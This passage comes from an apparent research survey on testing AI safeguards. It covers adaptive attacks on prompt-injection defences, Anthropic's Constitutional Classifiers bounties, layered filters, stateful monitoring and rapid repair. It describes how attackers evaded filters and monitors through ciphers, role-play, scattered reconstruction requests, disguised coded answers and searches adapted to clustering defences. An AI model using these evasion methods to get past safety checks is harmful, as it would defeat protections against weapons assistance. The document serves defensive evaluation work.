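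Critics can also object that Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, while commercial systems combine several. In one of their tests of two combined defences, adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign lowered the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, which is still far too high. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) argues for testing combined safeguards against an attacker who knows the configuration, because a combination that survives old attacks may have the same weakness as its parts.

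The results transfer only loosely from prompt injection to jailbreaks. A model facing a jailbreak can simply refuse, but, as He and colleagues point out, an agent under prompt injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task with the surrounding data. On the other hand, a developer can often prevent injections by limiting an agent's actions, which does little against most jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan all actions before reading any outside data, because most of their attacks could not succeed against such defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary success rates of 4.2% for static attacks and 2.6% for adaptive attacks against one defence outside the model.

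### What a failed attack can establish

A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence can be broken, but a failed one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Nasr and colleagues write that an unsuccessful test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Some checks can help researchers notice when an attack is too weak to test a defence. Athalye and colleagues recommend confirming that an attacker with more access does at least as well as one with less, and that attacks succeed more often when larger changes to the input are allowed. With no limit on the changes, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed. For a language model, researchers can run the same attack without the defence. If the attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is no evidence that the defence works.

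Adaptive attacks have low success rates against several newer prompt-injection defences. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the method that He and colleagues published in June 2026. *SpanGuard* (2026) compared its defence with AttriGuard using two versions of the search attack. The first version succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, while the second succeeded 0% of the time against SpanGuard and 19.4% against AttriGuard. An attacker can choose whichever version works better, so the figures that matter are the higher ones, 12.9% for SpanGuard and 19.4% for AttriGuard. If the paper had reported only the second version, SpanGuard would have appeared to stop every attack.

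These results are much better than those of most of the 12 earlier defences, but the developers of each defence ran the attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 image defences, most of which had passed their developers' adaptive tests. The jailbreak detector JBShield had also passed its developers' adaptive tests before Derya and Sunar broke it. Developers know best where a defence might be weak, but they have little reason to keep looking once their attacks fail.

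A failed adaptive attack shows only that attackers with particular knowledge, access, skill and time did not get through. The evidence is stronger when the attackers are independent, have broken similar defences before, and have a reason to continue, as in long paid programmes. Adaptive attacks also provide more evidence about unanticipated disguises than static tests do, because the attackers may try a format that the developer never considered. How much more depends on how inventive the attackers were, which a count of failed attempts does not measure.

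## Paid red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run several paid red-teaming programmes against its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has rebuilt the classifiers as attackers found weaknesses. The company has published its designs, the attackers' results and some of its own mistakes, so readers can follow a single defence through several rounds of attack and repair.

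### Training a filter from written rules

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues used the word "constitution" to mean a plain-English list of subjects that a filter should block and subjects that it should allow. For example, their chemical-weapons constitution blocks the purification of restricted chemicals and allows high-school chemistry and the chemistry of soap.

Language models generated most of the training examples, in these steps:

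1. A model without refusal training writes requests on the subjects in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. The examples then go through rewriting that keeps their meaning. This includes translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks, some of them spread over a long conversation.
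4. The team adds a large pool of harmless text to keep false positives down.

When a new danger appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate fresh examples. Sharma and colleagues also found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. This is encouraging for defence against new disguises, although somebody had to think of each kind.

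The input classifier also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. It needs this training because the output classifier never sees the prompt.

At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. Each training example has only one label, for the complete answer. The estimate that training compares with this label is

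estimate at token *t* = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × (highest score so far)

where *s*ₜ is the classifier's score at token *t*. The number ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate at the third token is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. The later version matches real use, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Starting with the simpler version makes training more stable.

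### The prototype and its bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype designed to be strict. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by this prototype, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They had to find one strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic described the system's design to them, offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

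Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on hours reported by the participants, who may have overstated them.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When passing required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

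Even these scores may overstate how much information leaked. In the best reports, red-teamers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that earned points because of their length.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. As with PIGuard, some attacks probably failed only because the system refused so much. The bounty showed that the approach could hold off a large group of motivated attackers, but not that it could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

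Sharma and colleagues estimated what partial answers might be worth to an attacker whose project takes 50 steps, all of which have to work. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. From the best participant's results, they assumed full detail for 60% of the steps and half detail for the other 40%, or 20 steps. The chance of finishing then falls by a factor of

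(0.95 / 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 376,000

They acknowledge that this is only an illustration, because a real person could often recover from a failed step by asking again. In this calculation, the protection also depends entirely on preventing universal jailbreaks, because one would return every step to 95%.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among the lessons of the project, because ordinary bugs can be as effective as jailbreaks. Filters can also be missing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations for 11 months.

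### The automated test

The next system guarded a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with computer-generated attacks on ten questions instead of a bounty. The attacks combined published jailbreaks, attacks their own staff had found, ciphers, translations and paraphrases. They discarded any prompt that did not produce a harmful answer even from a model without refusal training.

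A subset of 5,681 attacks used techniques and rewritings that were absent from step 2 of the training. Claude alone refused 14% of the attacks, and Claude with the classifiers refused over 95%. The paper reports these figures for held-out attacks, but Anthropic's announcement gives them for a set of 10,000 that also included many well-known attacks.

This hold-out test is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. First, Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the defence. Second, the attacks were new mainly to the input classifier. The output classifier received only the answers, which might resemble those in its training data even when the prompt was unfamiliar. It did better on the held-out attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this was partly because elaborate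 disguises led the model to write strange answers, which are easier to flag. A stronger model would write more normal answers.

They also checked whether the output classifier stopped harmful answers in time. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, it stopped the answer only after the user would have seen something harmful.

This version produced far fewer false positives than the prototype. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic reports that the rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

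### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

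Four entrants passed every level, all in the last two days of the seven-day event. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, which required including parts of an answer in the prompt and had to be changed for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The three tests differ in nearly every respect, so a result from one does not carry over to another:

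| | Prototype bounty | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | Computer-generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% refused | One universal jailbreak |
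| Effect on ordinary traffic | 44% refused | 0.38 points more refused | Not given |

Participants spent similar amounts of time on the bounty and the challenge, but only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. One likely reason is that the prototype used in the bounty was strict. Another is that the challenge graded answers automatically, so participants soon learned whether an attempt had worked. In the bounty, they mostly had one retry after hearing which of their answers had passed. Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in this respect, because a criminal could check an answer only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weaknesses they found.

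The most successful strategies used familiar kinds of attack: ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing alarming words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. In the automated test, no single way of rewriting the questions had got answers to all ten, but people who could adapt and combine their methods beat a similar system within a week. The adaptive tests on other defences show the same pattern.

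### Split requests and disguised answers

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, both of which came from checking the prompt and the answer separately.

In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the prompt scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent text, and the model puts them together. The input classifier receives only harmless fragments, and it has already run by the time the model starts to reassemble them and the harmful request becomes visible.

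In an output obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in disguised wording. If bread were a forbidden subject, the prompt might tell the model to replace "flour" and "yeast" with the names of garden materials. The answer would resemble advice about compost, and an output classifier that had not seen the prompt would have no basis for blocking it. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a code, but attackers found ways past it.

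Both kinds of attack can make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly when they were not disguised, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably develop attacks that reduce accuracy less.

Neither weakness was a new cipher or a format missing from the training data. The developers had to change the output classifier's input, because even thousands of added training examples of renamed ingredients would not have given it the information it needed.

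### Reading the whole exchange

The first change was to use an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone and then, as the model writes, checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. In the bread example, it would see both the code and the answer that uses it. It needed no special training for this, because a classifier trained on prompts worked well on whole exchanges.

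The combined classifier used 50% more compute than separate classifiers, mainly because a larger model now had to read the answers. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier passes any exchange it finds suspicious to the larger one instead of refusing the request, so it can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

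1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

instead of 1. More than three-quarters of that cost comes from the first stage, so the next saving had to come there. The researchers replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

### Probes and smoothing

The probe uses the same formula as the simple one described earlier, but applies it at every token and to the activations of all the model's layers at once:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

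probability of harm = σ(*z*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the combined list of activations at token *t*. Because the probe continues to run while the model writes, it could in principle catch a request that the model decodes only in its answer.

Because the classifier gives a probability of harm at every token, one odd token could stop a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average *z*ₜ over 16 tokens before applying σ. Suppose 15 tokens each have a *z* of −2 and one has a *z* of 8. The unusual token alone would give a probability of harm of 99.97%, but the average of −1.375 gives 20%. Harmful text should keep the score high over many tokens, so its average should also be high. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

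The labels cause another difficulty. Each one describes a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token equally, it would teach the probe to be suspicious of ordinary openings. The researchers instead give each token a weight proportional to

exp(smoothed *z*ₜ / τ)

where τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores. If an exchange had only two tokens, with smoothed scores of 3 and −3, the higher would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then treat the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident alarm in an exchange with a harmless label gets a large weight too, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

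The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 attacks from earlier red-teamers, none of whose attempts were in the training data. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks and flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers did.

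In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The results so far are consistent with this, but Derya and Sunar broke JBShield, a defense that also reads activations.

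### False positives and computing cost

For a fair comparison, Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, which used separate classifiers. The compute figures in this table are relative to that version.

| System | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
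| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic, compared with 23.7% for the January 2025 classifiers. Nearly all of the 1% comes from the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the classifier.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The rebuilt version with separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement does not come from the new design. The last step, from two classifiers to a probe and a classifier, raised refusals slightly. The 0.05% figure was measured over a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it counts every refusal, including any that were justified. The 0.38% figure was an increase in refusals measured in a small sample.

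### How much the vulnerability counts can show

Anthropic ran a bounty on each of the four systems. Participants again had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They divided the count by the number of queries participants sent, because some systems received far more attacks than others.

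A count this small could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. If findings occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* findings is

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

where λ is the expected number. For the final system, *k* is 1. An expected number below 0.025 would give at least one finding less than 2.5% of the time, and an expected number above 5.57 would give at most one less than 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for λ therefore runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives a rate between 0.1 and 28.1 per million. The other intervals in this table come from the same method.

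| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but all the intervals overlap. If it were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, the 14 findings would still split at least this favourably to it about 15% of the time.

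The three newer systems cannot be ranked, because their counts of 2, 5 and 1 findings are close to the 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6 expected if they all had the same rate. Together they had eight findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for separate classifiers. A difference that large in their favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, as one would expect given the two weaknesses it was meant to fix. The counts show no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, or that the large saving in compute made it much easier.

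The real uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest. Findings are not independent, since one skilled person may produce several, and a query is not a fixed amount of effort. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems:

- It gave participants free access instead of a limited budget of credits.
- It handed out practice questions with their grading checklists.
- It replaced four of the eight questions.
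- It raised the top reward to $35,000, paying more for universal attacks and less for partial ones.

Practice questions should make attackers more effective. Free access may lead them to send more careless queries, which would lower the rate without any change in the defence. Lower rewards for partial success could also lead people to report fewer partial attacks. It is hard to tell which effect is largest. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter less than the classifiers.

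Participants' self-reported times give a little more information, though they come from very few people. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the single exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours and did not get answers to every question.

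### Attackers outside the bounty

The bounty results appear more impressive for universal jailbreaks, meaning those that answer all eight questions. Participants found four against the separate classifiers and none against the two-stage system. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found about 3.3 on average in the 569,000 queries they sent to the two-stage system, with about a 4% chance of finding none.

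Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had therefore measured what its participants could do with the time and methods they had, and the count of 569,000 queries could not show that more capable attackers would break the same filter.

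No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 198,000 queries and roughly 1,700 hours. This is weaker evidence than the earlier result because, at the rate for separate classifiers, that many queries would produce only 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of none.

The automated optimization that Zhu and colleagues used to evade Anthropic's deployed classifier also cost the model little of its capability.

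Anthropic has since automated much of its own red-teaming. In October 2026, it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

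A developer with such a tool can look for weaknesses before releasing a classifier, test each repair within days, and use the successful attacks as training data. Outsiders may build similar tools, but they would have to send their queries through accounts that the developer can monitor and close. A bounty in which people find no universal jailbreak is now weaker evidence of safety than it was in early 2025, unless the participants had comparably strong automated tools.

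## Layered defences, monitoring and quick repair

Attackers have eventually bypassed most individual safeguards that researchers have tested seriously. Developers therefore combine safeguards, monitor for attacks in progress and repair the weaknesses they find. Combining safeguards helps more when they don't all miss the same attacks.

### When imperfect layers add up

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

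0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that all three miss the same 5% of attacks and that their other misses are independent. Each layer then misses 1/19 of the remaining 95%, and the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

With only two of these layers the rate would be 5.3%, so the third adds almost no protection. The average also understates the danger, because an attacker who finds a method in the shared 5% succeeds every time.

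*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that the case for layering depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), nuclear power engineers require layers to be independent so that a single cause cannot defeat several of them.

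For two layers that check the same input, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the general formula:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' own miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, the rates simply multiply.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command. The system should block 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

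| Pair of layers | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (miss 13.4%) and a judge (misses 10.5%) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges (each misses 10.5%) | 1.1% | 5.2% |

ρ is about 0.43 for the two judges. Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. More capable judges might not help either, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors.

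A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined defence. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Yang's test had no attacker, and the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection they were not written for. Cases that were hard for everyone also explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method of calculation.

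In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. They optimized an automated attack separately against each of seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests. They also ran the attack twice with no safeguard, and the two runs succeeded on much the same requests (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation between any two safeguards was not detectably different from this. Safeguards with seemingly very different mechanisms therefore did not fail on noticeably different requests, and much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others.

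Adding layers also increases false positives. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests can together block up to 3%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the full stack would have been expected to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts based on each layer's separate results, but it refused 83%.

A developer should choose layers that fail for different reasons, as Anthropic's probe and classifier tended to, and then attack the assembled system to check whether they do.

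### Checks that need no list of attacks

Developers can apply some checks to any text without predicting the attack. One is to decode the text before filtering it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a program that reverses seven encodings, including base64 and ROT13, and then searches four versions of each input for suspicious patterns. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reverses Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by the same number of places, and base64 before passing the text to an existing filter.

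Programs like these still rely on a list, but of encodings rather than attacks. A decoder can try all 25 Caesar shifts but not all 4 × 10²⁶ letter substitutions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports a scanner that recognized lookalike letters and several languages but missed base64 because it had no decoding step. Text may also be encoded more than once, so the paper recommends decoding until the text stops changing and scanning the result of each pass.

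In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues had a language model decode requests by restating them in plain words, which doesn't require a list of known encodings. Because decoding can lose evidence a filter needs, they also ran the filter on the undecoded text and blocked the request if either version looked harmful. This fixes some failures, but each extra version checked is another chance for a false positive.

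Another check flags text that is statistically odd. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the filter computes

surprise = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of *n* successive tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the surprise would be 0.69. For gibberish in which every token had a probability of 0.001, it would be 6.9.

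Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that measures how surprising text is, 16 tokens at a time, and a simpler check for unusual tokens. They set both to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Neither measurably reduced the success of an attack written in fluent sentences. The 1% rate did not hold on other collections of harmless text, so a developer would have to set the threshold using the service's own traffic.

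A stricter policy is to refuse anything the filter cannot read. This would stop an invented cipher that the model understands and the filter does not, but encoded text has many innocent uses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a base64 greeting to decode, a question about why web addresses contain "%20", and pronunciation practice in pinyin, the romanized spelling of Chinese. A service could reduce the harm to innocent users by asking them to resend the request in plain text, though not everyone could do so.

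Checking the answer avoids much of this difficulty, because weapon-making instructions look similar however someone asked for them. The most effective of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that read both prompts and answers, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But when another model rewrote the prompts, using a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% of the attacks succeeded.

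| Check | Disguises it misses | Harmless users it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, then filter | Ciphers the decoder cannot reverse | People whose text decodes into something alarming |
| Flag odd text | Fluent role-play, a change of tense, translation into a common language | Programmers, and speakers of languages the model knows poorly |
| Refuse unreadable text | Any disguise the filter can read but misjudges | Programmers and people solving puzzles |
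| Check the answer | Answers in code, and harmless-looking parts of a larger task | Students and researchers working on sensitive subjects |

A developer who used all four layers would have several chances to stop a request encoded in base64. A request reworded in the past tense, however, is readable, statistically normal and needs no decoding, so only the check on the answer would add anything to an ordinary input filter. The same can be true of other disguises made of fluent language.

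### Watching many queries together

An attacker usually needs many attempts to find a jailbreak, but a filter that assesses each query separately ignores the earlier attempts. A stateful defence uses stored information about earlier queries to assess later ones.

In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a design that Brown and colleagues had published earlier in the year to catch harmful tasks split across many accounts. It works in these steps:

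1. A classifier judges each query on its own.
2. Another model turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The query joins the group whose average vector is most similar to its own, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
4. When a group reaches five different queries, a language model reads them together and judges whether they look like an attack.
5. If they do, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group. If not, it reviews the group again as it grows.

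The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The defence required a similarity of at least 0.6. It grouped queries from all users together, because an attacker can use many accounts.

The researchers ran automated attacks using 35 harmful requests, chosen mostly because they had been hard to get past a filter. An attack counted as successful if the defence let the harmful request through. The study did not assess any answers, so these figures measure evasion of the filter, not whether attackers got useful help.

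| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Each query judged alone | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| Search led by a language model | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Separate attempts without feedback | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

These reductions are large, but when Sabolić and colleagues adapted the two searches to the defence, the searches succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time. They also built a second defence, which grouped queries by a summary of the request and a filter's internal activity as well as the text. An adapted attack succeeded against it 94% of the time.

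Grouping helps only if an attacker's queries end up in the same group and the reviewing model recognizes them as an attack. Both depend on text that the attacker writes. Researchers proposed a similar approach for image classifiers, called stateful defences, in 2019, and others later broke it with adaptive attacks.

Blocking a whole group also affects other people who ask about the same subject. The stateful defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the classifier alone. The harmless traffic excluded borderline prompts, so the rate would probably be higher in real use. An attacker sending only 0.1% of the traffic could deliberately roughly double the rate.

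The paper suggests possible improvements but no complete repair. A defence could link queries by something other than text similarity. It could also use classifiers trained for the task instead of general-purpose models following instructions. The model that reviews groups runs less often than the query classifier, so a developer could use a stronger model there. Better instructions for that model might also reduce false positives.

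Sabolić and colleagues tried to improve the query classifier by rewriting its instructions. This cut the success rate of a strengthened version of the search led by a language model from about 26% to 0%, without increasing false positives. The fully adapted search still succeeded 87% of the time.

The tested defence had no information about accounts. A real company could also consider who sent the queries, how they paid and when the account was opened. An attacker cannot change these details just by rewording a prompt. The study does not show how much this information would help against someone with many accounts.

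### Recognizing an unknown source of attacks

Developers can also use monitoring to detect new kinds of attack. Persist-3, which Qian and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether any known source (one attack method used on one model) explains a run of attack prompts.

The detector measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those typical of each known source. It then converts the distance into a conformal *p*-value, which compares the new prompt with *n* stored prompts from that source:

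*p* = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose nine stored prompts have distances of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the new prompt has a distance of 8. One stored prompt is at least as far away, so *p* = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. If the new prompt came from the same source as the stored prompts, its distance would be equally likely to have any rank, so a *p*-value of 0.2 or lower would occur at most 20% of the time. A small *p*-value is therefore evidence that the prompt came from a different source.

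A single odd prompt is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts, separately for each known source. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best, and raises an alarm if that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. In the main test the threshold was 2.556, while prompts from a known source should average about 1. Nine stored prompts would be too few to reach this threshold, since the lowest possible *p*-value would be 0.1 and −log 0.1 is only 2.30.

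Taking the lowest average avoids false alarms when an attacker only switches from one known method to another. For example, if the averages for two known sources are 0.9 and 3.1, the first source still explains the prompts, but if they are 2.8 and 3.1, neither source does.

Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods on four open models, treating one method at a time as unknown. The detector Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to an unknown method and raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams that each came from a single known method. A detector that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8% of the switches, but old evidence continues to influence it.

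The researchers then replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B to see what an alarm would add to two existing filters. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review.

| Filter | Successful attacks blocked by the filter alone | With Persist-3 | Extra prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 12.1% |

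The gains of about 7 percentage points assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer, and they depend on the new attack being unlike every known one. Across the 11 methods, Persist-3 detected a method more often the farther it was from the nearest known source (r = 0.98). A variant that produces nearly the same activations as an old attack would raise no alarm, though existing filters may have a better chance of catching it.

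Detection also depends on the attacker using the new method for long enough. When unknown and known methods alternated every 12 prompts, Persist-3 detected 45% of the unknown stretches. When they alternated every three prompts, it detected only 8%, although it raised at least one alarm in 61% of the streams. None of these tests used attacks adapted to the detector.

A more basic limitation is that the streams contained only attack prompts. Harmless questions may also look unlike every known attack, so a developer could not simply run Persist-3 on all of a chatbot's traffic. The developer would first need to pick out suspicious prompts, and a disguised attack that looked innocent at that stage would never reach the detector.

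### Repair after discovery

After someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can try to block similar ones before other people use them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a single example can provide.

The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, each with an input filter. For each kind, the defender saw one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of it that asked for other harmful things. The researchers then trained the filter on the imitations and harmless queries.

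The training cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new prompts of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions. The known cipher examples used a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The factor of 15 is an average over all the kinds, so it does not measure how well the training worked against Morse code.

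Using all 1,000 imitations rather than none cut the average attack success rate over both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. These blocked the original kinds of attack well but did much worse on the altered ones, presumably because the rules depended more on exact wording. The trained filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

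In this experiment the defender had already seen a close relative of every test attack. The results are good evidence that discovering one attack can protect against many variants, but the experiment did not test the first use of a new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know about the repair method may design attacks around it.

A developer can also look for attacks before anyone else uses them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) set an attacker model against a defending model. The attacker started with strategies from ten published papers and used its failed attempts to generate new prompts. Whenever enough prompts succeeded, or the attacker reached its limit on rounds, the researchers trained the defending model to refuse the successful ones.

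The defender was a Circuit Breakers model, the kind that Nasr and colleagues later broke completely. At first the attacker succeeded on 55% of 100 harmful goals, with eight tries at each. Training the attacker on its own successful prompts raised its success rate to 73%, and training the defender then cut it to 4%. The attacker then improved to 9%, and more defender training lowered that to 7%. With only 100 goals, the drop from 9% to 7% could easily be chance.

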